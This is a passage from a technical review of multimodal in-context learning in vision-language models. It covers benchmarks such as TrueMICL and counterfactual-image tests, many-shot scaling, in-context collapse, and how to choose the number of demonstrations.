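Qwen-VL-Chat and IDEFICS-80B did little better than chance at choosing between the two names, though IDEFICS-80B reached 94.7% when the same pictures had their real names. In 2024, GPT-4V and LLaVA-OneVision did clearly learn from the demonstrations. Only the largest of three LLaVA-OneVision models improved with more shots on every task.

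Repeating the example in the one-shot prompt improved Qwen-VL-Chat's use of made-up names but did not help consistently on the other tasks. For operator induction, we would expect this from the worked item, since a repeated example adds no evidence about the operation.

Newer models have nearly solved the naming task. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought*, ran a version with five kinds of object. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 19.5% with no demonstrations, about chance for five names, then 80.0% with one per class and 98.5% with four. GPT-4.1 scored 96.5% with one per class and 100% with two. They chose the demonstrations automatically by similarity to the query, so some of this accuracy may come from copying the label of the most similar picture. The scores can't be compared directly with those from the two-name version.

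*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1% on operator induction after training that spelled out the rules behind the examples. It averaged 64.9% on VL-ICL's counting task, where the prompt gives an attribute such as a colour and the model has to infer from the demonstrations that the answer is the number of matching objects.

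### What arbitrary labels can and can't show

Arbitrary labels can be made-up names, numbered classes, or real words that the experimenter has reassigned, such as "dog" for pictures of lions. With any of these, a model gets no help from already knowing what things are called.

A model can pass a test that relabels familiar images without comparing one picture with another. It can recognise a lion and translate the demonstrations into the text rule "lion means dax". *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* raises this objection. Success on such a test shows that the model has attached a new name to a concept it already knew, which is real but modest learning. Xu and colleagues put their training episodes for binding new words to unseen visual concepts in a separate category.

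Failure is hard to interpret as well. When Wang and colleagues found that numbered classes lowered in-context accuracy, the models might have been unable to match the pictures, or they might have matched them and then lost track of the labels. The researchers separated the two by asking about one pair of pictures at a time. For each support image $x_{n,k}$ of class $n$, the model says whether it shows the same class as the query $x$, and the predicted class is

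$$\hat y = \arg\max_n \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{Yes}}(x, x_{n,k}),$$

where $K$ is the number of examples per class and $\ell_{\text{Yes}}$ is the model's raw score for the token "Yes". This is close to Matching Networks, with a vision-language model as the measure of similarity. It raised accuracy substantially with real and with numbered labels, across datasets that included Lego bricks, yoga poses and Egyptian hieroglyphs. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models could evidently compare the pictures, but they did not make good use of this ability when all the demonstrations were in one prompt.

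### TrueMICL

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, designed TrueMICL so that the pictures in the demonstrations would be indispensable. (They published it with DARA, a training method that increases attention to images.) They set five rules for its tasks:

- The model cannot solve the task without the demonstration images.
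- The relation between image and text is unusual in training data.
- The vision encoder can easily perceive what matters in the image.
- The reasoning is within the language model's ability.
- Software can generate more items and adjust their difficulty.

The benchmark has 860 examples in seven tasks. Each task has 30 examples for demonstrations and 100 queries, except the one on film characters, which has 50. The table gives accuracy with no demonstrations and with four random ones.

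| Task | What the demonstrations supply | Qwen2-VL-7B | Idefics3-8B | Phi-3.5-Vision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator induction | The hidden operation | 14%, 67% | 7%, 16% | 9%, 14% | 8%, 100% |
| Clock math | What to do with the two numbers the hands point to | 24%, 31% | 1%, 9% | 4%, 17% | 2%, 87% |
| Outlier detection | Which feature of the odd shape to name | 41%, 87% | 50%, 60% | 39%, 62% | 26%, 99% |
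| CLEVR count | Which objects to count | 34%, 86% | 19%, 25% | 8%, 24% | 4%, 96% |
| Sudoku | The pattern behind the missing digits | 88%, 93% | 53%, 87% | 47%, 85% | 94%, 100% |
| Palindrome | The pattern in a number | 30%, 96% | 28%, 29% | 33%, 42% | 33%, 97% |
| Character | New names for recent film characters | 23%, 83% | 24%, 68% | 21%, 68% | Not tested |

Sudoku fails the first design rule, since Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o solved most of it without demonstrations, presumably because they had learned the puzzle in training. A harder version fit the rule better, with GPT-4o's score rising from 0% without demonstrations to 91% with them. Twenty human participants generally failed the tasks without demonstrations and improved with them.

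Averages over the seven tasks show what the pictures contribute:

| Model | No demonstrations | Four, without images | Four, random | Four, retrieved by image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.4% | 41.0% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 26.0% | 29.1% | 42.0% | 43.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23.0% | 27.9% | 44.6% | 47.1% |

Text alone provided between a tenth and a quarter of the gain from random demonstrations, and the rest required the images. Retrieval added 9 to 17 points on film characters, where the most similar picture probably shows the same person and the model can copy the name. On the other six tasks it added less than a point on average. Such a small gain makes sense if a task has a single rule, because "1 ? 3 = 4" shows that the operator is addition whatever digits are in the query.

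Chen and colleagues describe their benchmark as challenging for current models, which was fair for the two weaker open models but not for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that scored at least 87% on every task it took with four demonstrations. For more recent models, the remaining difficulty seems to depend on the instruction. For example, Shabtay and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B did much worse on two of the tasks when the prompt did not hint at the rule.

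### Pictures that contradict the training prior

A model can answer "How many legs does this animal have?" by recognising a peacock and recalling that birds have two legs, or by finding the legs in the picture and counting them. On an ordinary photograph the two methods agree, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* separates them with edited pictures. It also describes in-context learning as a shift of probability between methods. With $c$ for one combination of skills,

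$$p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x, S).$$

This has the same form as the posterior predictive distribution, with ways of answering in place of tasks. The formula also implies a cost, which some invented numbers make visible. Suppose recall always gives "two" for a peacock, counting is right 80% of the time, and demonstrations raise the weight on counting from 0.1 to 0.8:

| Weight on counting | Three-legged peacock, $p(\text{three})$ | Ordinary peacock, $p(\text{two})$ |
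|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Accuracy rises sharply on the edited picture. It falls somewhat on the ordinary one, because recall gives the right answer there and counting is less reliable. If counting were right only 30% of the time, the same shift would raise $p(\text{three})$ to just 0.24 and lower $p(\text{two})$ to 0.44.

The benchmark has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming an animal's colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. It contains 650 real images, which agree with the usual answer, and 510 *counterfactual* ones, which contradict it. For example, an octagonal stop sign might become a diamond while everything else stays the same. Google's Gemini produced both kinds, so a model could not tell them apart by detecting that software had made one of them. Two people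 labelled every picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only pictures for which both labels matched it. They rejected 426 of the 936 counterfactual candidates.

The researchers tested 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 shots, with ten fixed support sets for each nonzero shot count. They balanced the answer labels and used equal numbers of real and counterfactual demonstrations where possible. The two largest Qwen3-VL models gained mainly on counterfactual queries, whereas learning the answer format would help about equally on real and counterfactual queries. The table shows the change in percentage points from 0 to 16 shots.

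| Task | 32B, counterfactual | 32B, real | 235B, counterfactual | 235B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |
| All five | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

The losses on real images are largest for counting, as the formula predicts for an unreliable skill. Direction is the least clean comparison because every counterfactual direction query has the answer "up" or "down" and no real one does. Demonstrations that only made those two words more likely would produce the same pattern.

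The demonstrations may improve counting partly by clarifying the question. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be about the species, and a five-legged dog in the support set shows that it is about the picture. Clarification can't explain all of the gains, because the colour and shape questions explicitly refer to "this image".

The models also do more than learn to avoid the usual answer. A model that always avoided it and guessed among the other leg counts would score about 25% on counterfactual pictures and zero on real ones. On counterfactual counting, Gemma-4 31B rose from 21.3% to 70.1%. Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 4.2% to 35.8%, a large gain that still left most of its answers wrong.

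### How large the gains are

The study reports that 16 demonstrations improved models of about 30 billion parameters from five families by 9.7 to 30.3 points on real and counterfactual images combined. Its task-by-task results support only part of that range. The last column averages these results, weighting each task by its number of images.

| Model | No demonstrations | 16 shots | Reported gain | Gain from task results |
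|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% | 11.5 | 11.1 |

Most of the discrepancy comes from the zero-shot figures. InternVL3.5's task results, for example, average 67.4%, not 52.4%. The split between real and counterfactual images also has an inconsistency. The 32B Qwen model gained 15.1 points on counterfactual images, which make up 44% of the total, and lost 1.6 points on real ones. Its overall gain should therefore be about 5.7 points, but the reported gain is 9.7. The direction of the effect is consistent, with 23 of the 25 combinations of task and model improving. Its size is much less certain, particularly for InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which barely changed on counting.

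The evidence that the content of the demonstrations matters is stronger. On all the counting images, real and counterfactual, Qwen3-VL 32B gave these results with 16 demonstrations of different kinds:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals and leg counts | 54.4% |
| Counting plain shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
| Naming traffic signs' shapes | 25.2% |
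| Blank images in place of the animals | 28.4% |

Blanking the pictures lowered accuracy to below the zero-shot level, even though the answers, format and length of the prompt stayed the same. Demonstrations of counting plain shapes helped, although they contain no information about animals, which fits the idea that demonstrations lead the model to count. With a misleading hint before the query, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs", demonstrations still raised accuracy from 28.9% to 51.0%.

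Turning on the models' reasoning mode did not consistently improve these results.

### Small models

Smaller models responded weakly to demonstrations. Over 16 shots, Qwen3-VL 4B gained only 0.3 points on counterfactual colours and 2.3 on counterfactual shapes, but 6.2 on real colours and 8.8 on real shapes. That pattern looks more like learning the answer format than overcoming a training prior. The 8B model lost 11.5 points on counterfactual directions.

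Shuffling the answers in 32 demonstrations gives a similar result. On simple pictures of shapes, the 2B model's accuracy went from 63.7% with no demonstrations to 63.4%, as if the pairing of picture and answer made no difference. The 235B model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5% because it was using the shuffled answers.

Some small models did much worse with demonstrations than without them. Qwen3.5 4B counted circles correctly 95.0% of the time with no demonstrations and 23.3% with 16. The cause is unclear. The study suggests that prompts of more than 100,000 tokens may be responsible, but that seems unlikely. The images were 512 pixels square, and an image that size usually takes 256 to 324 tokens, so 16 demonstrations and a query would come to well under 10,000.

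### Redirecting a skill and learning a rule

If demonstrations bring out a skill that the model already has, it should be possible to bring it out without them. The researchers gave the model no demonstrations and, while it answered, blocked the image tokens in each query that carried the identity of the animal or sign. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3% on counting and from 80.3% to 95.3% on colour. Blocking the same number of other image tokens lowered counting accuracy to 28.2% and raised colour accuracy only to 83.8%. On colour, removing the misleading identity cue worked slightly better than 16 demonstrations, which gave 92.2%, so the model could already identify the colour and the demonstrations can't have taught it to.

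Demonstrations can prompt a model to count, but a few examples evidently do little if it lacks the skill to count well. They helped less with pictures of four- and five-legged animals than with lower counts. The researchers also made 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which there is no usual answer to overcome. Demonstrations with the same number of shapes as the query helped for some counts and hurt for others, including 10 and 15.

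These gains are therefore a form of task recognition, although a more useful one than learning the answer format. They don't show that a model can learn a new rule. The study also has some evidence on whether models can do that, from control tasks that hide what the question refers to. One asks for the shape of "the target object" in a picture of several objects, and only the demonstrations reveal that the target is always the red one. Another asks which way an abstract object faces, and the model has to work out which side is the front from the object's coloured markers.

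| Model | Hidden target's shape, 0 and 16 shots | Abstract object's direction, 0 and 16 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 61.7%, 64.2% | 22.5%, 71.4% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 60.0%, 58.0% | 15.0%, 37.9% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 67.9%, 81.1% | 15.8%, 92.0% |

Gemma's accuracy on direction rose from about chance to 92.0%, which is hard to explain unless it learned some of the convention from the pictures. Yet the rule "the target is the red one", which looks simpler, had almost no effect on the other two models. Results also varied greatly with the choice of support set. The standard deviation for Qwen3-VL on direction was 28 points, so experiments that each used a single support set could have reached very different conclusions.

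### Why ordinary questions show so little

These results are consistent with the finding that demonstrations hardly affect ordinary visual question answering, where the query alone usually determines the answer. The counterfactual study's questions about real images are of this kind, and 16 demonstrations changed the two large models' accuracy on them by less than three points.

TrueMICL allows the comparison within a single model. On VQAv2, Qwen2-VL scored 78.6% with no demonstrations, 78.7% with four without images, and 79.1% with four complete ones. The corresponding averages on TrueMICL were 36.4%, 41.0% and 77.7%. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* reported in 2024 that images had little influence on in-context learning, but it tested older models and used tasks where the demonstration images could add little. An evaluator who tested Qwen3-VL 32B only on real pictures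 would have seen its accuracy fall by 1.6 points and might well have concluded that the model could not use demonstrations.

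## Setting the number of demonstrations

For an ideal predictor, another relevant demonstration can't raise the expected log loss. Such a predictor gives exactly $p(y \mid x, S)$, so its expected loss is the entropy of the answer given the prompt. If $d$ is one more demonstration of the same task, then

$$H(y \mid x, S) - H(y \mid x, S, d) = \mathbb{E}_d\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, S, d) \,\|\, p(y \mid x, S)\big) \ge 0.$$

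The saving is the average KL divergence between the predictions with and without the demonstration $d$. It is zero if $d$ never changes the prediction, and no demonstration has a negative saving on average.

The Bayesian learner in the coloured-shapes example has a prior of 0.7 for the shape rule and a 10% slip rate. With no demonstrations, its expected loss on the blue circle is 0.925 bits. If it is shown a red square, the label is "dax" with probability 0.34, which leaves 0.834 bits of uncertainty about the blue circle's label, and "wug" with probability 0.66, which leaves 0.575 bits. On average, this demonstration lowers the expected loss to 0.663 bits and raises expected accuracy from 66% to 82%, while a red circle would not reduce the expected loss at all.

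The guarantee holds only on average. If the user follows the colour rule but mislabels the red square "wug", the learner's probability for the correct answer drops from 0.34 to 0.136 and its loss rises from 1.56 to 2.87 bits. Two red squares labelled "dax" reduce the expected loss to 0.536 bits, but more demonstrations cannot reduce it below 0.469 bits, because even a learner that knew the rule for certain could not predict the user's labelling slips.

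### Why a real model can get worse

A real model's expected loss is the entropy of the answer given the query and demonstrations, plus the KL divergence from the ideal prediction to the model's prediction. Extra demonstrations lower the entropy but can raise the divergence. If the divergence rises by more than the entropy falls, the loss rises and accuracy often falls.

Demonstrations are most likely to hurt performance when they can add little information about the answer. If the query is a clear photograph of a cat and "cat" is among the listed labels, the model has almost no uncertainty for demonstrations to reduce. They may still help with the answer format, but otherwise they can only leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

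Gupta and colleagues traced part of the problem to the images. They gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B two VL-ICL tasks, operator induction and counting, with the demonstrations as either images or text. Accuracy rose steadily with more text demonstrations but not with more image demonstrations, and a more detailed instruction lowered accuracy on the image version. The model could evidently infer the rule when it didn't have to extract the facts from images. They suspect that irrelevant detail in the image features overwhelms the model.

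### Many-shot results from 2024

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 demonstrations. Their 14 datasets covered classification, question answering and locating objects, and the images included pets, satellite views, skin lesions and drug molecules. They kept the classes balanced as they added demonstrations. The classification prompts always listed the class names, so even the zero-shot prompt contained the label words.

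To summarise each curve, they fitted a straight line through the zero-shot score:

$$A(K) = A(0) + b \log_{10}(K + 1).$$

The slope $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase in $K + 1$. The table shows five of the ten classification datasets, with accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | GPT-4o, zero-shot and best | GPT-4o slope | Gemini 1.5 Pro, zero-shot and best | Gemini slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (land use from satellites) | 55.4, 84.2 | 19.4 | 36.2, 74.2 | 20.6 |
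| HAM10000 (skin disease) | 34.9, 53.6 | 5.9 | 33.3, 56.5 | 6.9 |
| FIVES (eye disease) | 31.7, 37.5 | 0.3 | 25.8, 55.0 | 7.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 83.1, 94.1 | −3.7 | 85.3, 97.4 | 4.3 |
| DrugOOD (drug binding) | 50.0, 55.0 | 2.0 | 48.0, 55.5 | 2.0 |

Gemini's performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations on nine of the ten classification datasets, and it was still improving at the largest number tried on eight of the 14 datasets overall. With logarithmic growth, however, each equal gain takes many more demonstrations than the last. At a slope of 20.6, going from 9 to 99 demonstrations adds 20.6 points, and gaining another 20.6 takes 900 more demonstrations, for a total of 999.

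GPT-4o's accuracy changed less regularly. On many datasets it dropped sharply with the first demonstrations and then rose above the zero-shot level. This V-shaped curve explains how its slope on Oxford Pets can be negative even though its best score is 11 points above zero-shot. The open models Llama 3.2 Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5 did not benefit from demonstrations.

The "best" scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best shot count using the test images themselves. DrugOOD is a balanced two-class task with 200 test images, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a score of 55.5% may be no better than guessing. The 38-point gain on EuroSAT is far too large to be due to chance.

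The main experiments also put many queries into one request, so each answer could draw on the other queries. This can itself change accuracy, much as in the joint prediction method of Gadetsky and colleagues. In a zero-shot test on wildlife photographs, adding 49 other unlabelled images raised Gemini's accuracy by 6.5 points, and labelling those images with the model's own guesses raised it by another 5.5. Batching is attractive in practice because it lowers cost. An 810-shot prompt cost $1.84 for a single query but $0.04 per query when 50 queries shared it.

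### Shot curves for newer models

Some tests of newer commercial models use only a few demonstrations, so they can't show whether the trend of 2024 continues at hundreds of shots. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick one medical image of typical anatomy and one of atypical anatomy as demonstrations. This did not close the gap in accuracy between typical and atypical queries. Shabtay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on five TrueMICL tasks with one, two and four shots. It averaged 76.1%, with 99.6% on naming shapes but only 36.1% on clock arithmetic. The average doesn't show whether accuracy changed with the number of shots, but the low clock score leaves room for more demonstrations to help.

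In the same study, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B gained nine points between two and four demonstrations and another 18 between four and 16, reaching 84.6%. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports that the largest Qwen3-VL models likewise kept improving from 16 to 32 demonstrations. Both studies chose tasks where the demonstrations add something that a model would not otherwise use.

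The gains are smaller on other tasks. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) found median gains of 6 to 7 points across seven vision-language models with up to five shots. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) reports only modest gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B between one and four shots on outlier detection. A flat curve on that task is ambiguous because one demonstration may already show which feature to name, leaving little for the next three to add.

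Size and training matter as well. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) compared zero, one and three shots on 21 benchmarks. For the smallest models the curves overlapped throughout training. In larger ones, the few-shot scores pulled ahead as training went on. (The effect isn't confined to text output: in *Video models are in-context learners* (2026), two models that generate video also made fewer errors with more examples.)

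When class labels are arbitrary, a prompt needs at least one demonstration per class. *MMLongBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a many-shot test with 50 classes whose names are replaced with numbers. Its longest prompts, of 128,000 tokens, hold about 500 images, or ten per class. By the same ratio, a prompt of 8,000 tokens holds about 31 images, so some classes have no example and a model can only guess their numbers. Taken together, the benchmark's long-context tasks were difficult for both the commercial and the open models among the 46 tested.

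### Natural, shuffled and arbitrary labels

Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, measured how accuracy changes from the first demonstration onward. He tested 11 open models of 0.5 to 11 billion parameters and four commercial ones (Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). He tested the open models on three image classification tasks: everyday photographs from the CIFAR collection, items of clothing, and computer-drawn shapes. Each task had four classes, so chance accuracy was 0.25. The demonstrations had their natural labels, the same labels shuffled, or arbitrary words as labels.

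From the natural and arbitrary curves he computes two separate numbers. With $A(K)$ for accuracy at $K$ shots,

$$\text{robustness} = A_{\text{natural}}(K_{\max}) - A_{\text{natural}}(0), \qquad \text{learning} = A_{\text{arbitrary}}(K_{\max}) - A_{\text{arbitrary}}(0).$$

Robustness is near zero if the model's existing ability survives the demonstrations, and negative if they damage it. Learning is positive if the model acquires the arbitrary names. These are some of the results on the CIFAR photographs:

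| Model | Shots | Natural labels | Robustness | Arbitrary labels | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 16 | 0.94 to 0.44 | −0.50 | 0.28 to 0.35 | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 0.92 to 0.64 | −0.28 | 0.28 to 0.32 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 8 | 0.84 to 0.24 | −0.60 | 0.28 to 0.16 | −0.12 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 8 | 0.80 to 0.73 | −0.07 | 0.28 to 0.31 | +0.03 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 8 | 1.00 to 0.71 | −0.29 | 0.40 to 0.21 | −0.19 |
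| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16 | 0.96 to 0.79 | −0.17 | 0.32 to 0.80 | +0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 0.96 to 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.24 to 0.61 | +0.37 |

Rostami sorts the 11 models into three groups. Seven collapse with natural labels and don't learn arbitrary ones. SmolVLM-2B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B resist the collapse but don't learn arbitrary labels either. Only the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models resist the collapse and learn arbitrary labels.

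The two measures are useful because an accuracy curve with natural labels doesn't distinguish SmolVLM-2B, which mostly ignores its demonstrations, from a model that uses them but gains no new information. The division between resistant and collapse-prone models is less convincing, since LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 29 points and counts as resistant, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 28 and counts as prone to collapse. Learning scores also have an unreliable baseline. With arbitrary labels and no demonstrations, a model can only guess, yet starting accuracies ranged from 0.08 to 0.50 across all the tasks.

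He concludes that how developers post-train a model, rather than its size, decides whether it collapses. In his own panel, size also seems to matter. Four families include a smaller and a larger model, and in each one only the smaller model collapses. Size is a poor guide across families, as the 11-billion-parameter Llama shows. Nobody has varied the post-training while holding the rest of a model fixed, so his claim about post-training is untested.

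### The damage of the first shot

Most of Qwen2-VL-2B's drop in accuracy came with the first demonstration. With natural labels, its accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.43 after one demonstration, recovered to 0.61 after two, and was 0.38 at 64. All of its answers were still valid labels, so formatting errors didn't cause the drop. A full context window can't explain it either, since a single image was enough.

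Rostami tracks a *copy rate*, the share of predictions that repeat the most recent demonstration's label:

$$r(K) = \Pr[\hat y = a_K].$$

With one demonstration, the model repeated the demonstration's label 83% of the time, which accounts for the drop almost exactly. The four classes are balanced, so that label is correct for a quarter of the queries. A model that repeated it 83% of the time, including every time it was correct, and answered the other 17% of queries correctly would score 0.25 + 0.17 = 0.42.

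Copying the latest label explains less of the lost accuracy at higher shot counts, although Rostami attributes almost all of the loss to it. As shots increased, the copy rate settled at about 0.35 to 0.42. A perfect classifier would match the latest label at a rate of 0.25, so as few as 17 in 100 predictions may have been mistaken copies, while 56 in 100 were wrong at 16 shots. The model may have been copying earlier labels, or the extra pictures may have lowered its accuracy in some other way. Shuffling the labels barely changed its accuracy, so it made little use of which label went with which picture.

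Learning arbitrary labels took longer. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 0.31 after two demonstrations, 0.57 after four, 0.72 after eight and 0.80 after 16. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because two demonstrations can show at most two of the four labels. But a learner given the list of labels could score 0.75 after seeing two different classes, by getting those two right and guessing between the remaining labels for the others. Qwen2-VL-7B needed 16 demonstrations to do slightly better than that.

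Rostami's explanation is that demonstrations interfere with the model's training prior. This is odd for natural labels, because a picture of a cat labelled "cat" agrees with that prior. Redundancy fits the results better. If the demonstrations give an ideal predictor almost no new information, any change they cause in the model's answers appears as worse performance. On ScienceQA, where demonstrations can teach the multiple-choice format, the same 2-billion-parameter model improved from 0.18 to 0.29.

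### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the limits of the evidence

Adding demonstrations barely changed the scores of three of the four commercial models on CIFAR photographs with natural labels. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 0.88 with no demonstrations to 0.12 with four, then partly recovered. With arbitrary labels, all four models improved, including Sonnet, and reached 0.50 to 0.89 with eight demonstrations.

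The commercial tests used only 24 to 40 queries per cell, and the natural-label curves come from a single seed. With about 25 queries, 0.12 means three correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%. The fall from 0.88 is too large to be sampling error, but the apparent drop below chance could be. Rostami also used a stricter instruction to reply in one word only for the arbitrary labels, because these models tend to answer at length. Some of Sonnet's failures with natural labels may therefore have been answers that the scoring software couldn't match to the list. Someone should repeat the curve with the stricter instruction before relying on it.

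Another concern is that every image was only 112 by 112 pixels, or about 16 visual tokens for Claude. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.15 on TextVQA with no demonstrations, while the somewhat larger Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 79.1% in *Mimicking or Reasoning*. The small images probably explain most of this gap, and a model that gets little detail from the query image may rely more on the labels in its prompt.

The weakest models collapse partly because they stop producing valid labels. After LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and SmolVLM-500M collapsed, 90% to 98% of their answers were not valid labels, so their accuracy scores are a poor measure of how they used the demonstrations.

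Other studies also support the basic effect. Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues found similar losses with one demonstration per class, and similar losses appeared in the counterfactual study when Qwen3.5 4B counted circles. The damage may be reversible, since Rostami restored learning in Qwen2-VL-2B by training a small adapter.

### Finding where the curve turns

No number of demonstrations is safe for every model and task, so it has to be chosen by testing. For models that a user cannot modify, Rostami proposes an automatic rule that selects the largest number of demonstrations, $K$, whose copy rate stays below a chosen limit. The rule needs no correct answers, but it did badly in his own comparison. On the CIFAR photographs with arbitrary labels, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.21 under the rule and 0.38 with all 16 demonstrations. A low copy rate doesn't mean that the model is learning, and cutting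 demonstrations removes the only source of the arbitrary labels. The copy rate is more useful for explaining poor scores than for choosing $K$.

A few hundred labelled cases outside the test set are a better basis for choosing the number of demonstrations. The evaluator runs the same cases with different numbers of demonstrations, such as 0, 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and records accuracy and log loss for each. Larger sets of demonstrations should contain the smaller ones, so that differences in the results reflect the number of demonstrations and not a change of examples. The evaluator should average the results for each number over several sets of demonstrations.

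Counting copies of the latest label only when that label is wrong for the query helps avoid mistaking correct answers for copying.

Suppose the factory has four part numbers and 200 held-out photographs, and gets these invented results:

| Shots | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Repeats the latest label when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.45 | – |
| 1 | 48% | 1.90 | 41% |
| 4 | 71% | 1.10 | 14% |
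| 8 | 78% | 0.86 | 9% |
| 16 | 80% | 0.80 | 8% |
| 32 | 80% | 0.97 | 15% |

Accuracy falls below the zero-shot level of 60% with one demonstration, so someone who stopped testing there would choose to use none. But the high copy rate with one demonstration suggests trying more, because the model has only one label to copy. With four demonstrations, one for each part number, accuracy is already above 60%.

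Log loss starts to rise after 16 demonstrations, from 0.80 bits to 0.97 at 32, so the model puts less probability on the correct answers overall. The copy rate also nearly doubles. Accuracy is the same at 16 and 32, so an evaluator who plotted only accuracy might see no harm in choosing 32.

The choice between 8 and 16 shots is closer. The two-point difference in accuracy is four photographs out of 200. Because both runs used the same photographs, the evaluator can count the answers that changed. If 12 went from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, 20 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about half the time. A change of 22 gains and 8 losses from 4 to 8 shots would be hard to attribute to chance. Eight shots is a sensible choice if image tokens are expensive, and 16 is sensible if the factory uses the probabilities and the small improvement in log loss holds up.

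The chosen number's score on these 200 photographs will be slightly too high, because the evaluator picked it for doing well on them. A fresh set of cases gives a fair estimate. The evaluator also needs to repeat the test whenever the model, the labels or the method of choosing demonstrations changes. Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B belong to the same family, but with 16 demonstrations one scored 0.44 and the other 0.79.

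## Finding and repairing the fault inside the model

Choosing a good number of demonstrations can work around a model's weakness without explaining it. A model that gets the query wrong may have misread the demonstration images, failed to work out the rule, or worked out the rule but not applied it. Two studies from 2026 examined the internal workings of vision-language models to find where the process fails, and several groups have built repairs.

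### The same task in words and in pictures

In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Yu Wang and Li gave models the same odd-one-out task in two forms. One form shows a group of objects in a picture, and the other describes them in a sentence. In each group, one colour and one shape stand out. The right answer is the odd colour for half of the queries and the odd shape for the other half, and only the demonstrations show which one the user wants.

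Without demonstrations, even a model that perceives everything correctly has to guess which feature to name, so its expected score is at most 50%.

| Model | Text, 0 and 4 shots | Images, 0 and 4 shots | Gap at 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8%, 88.4% | 45.2%, 63.6% | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0%, 80.5% | 43.6%, 76.1% | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4%, 91.4% | 44.6%, 72.9% | 18.5 |
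| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0%, 89.7% | 48.0%, 78.8% | 10.9 |

Poor perception probably explains only part of the gap. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's zero-shot score of 45.2% suggests that it correctly named one of the two odd features in about 90% of the pictures, and that about half of those answers were for the wrong feature. If it had perceived the pictures equally well with demonstrations and always chosen the right feature, it would have scored about 90%, not 63.6%. This estimate is rough, since the same reasoning would limit the model to 78% on the text form, where it scored 88.4%.

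The researchers sorted the errors into two kinds. In one, the model named the wrong feature, such as a shape after four demonstrations about colour. In the other, it named the right feature but gave the wrong value, such as "square" for "star". Both kinds were more common with images.

Errors of the first kind are surprising, because four answers such as "green" and "red" show that the user wants a colour, whatever the pictures contain. Models don't necessarily use this clue. On the similar task in TrueMICL, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B only the demonstrations' text, and it scored 46.3%, compared with 86.7% when it also had the images.

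### Forming the rule and applying it

Yu Wang and Li divide in-context learning into forming the rule from the demonstrations and applying it to the query. They measured attention at every layer of the language model to see when each step happens.

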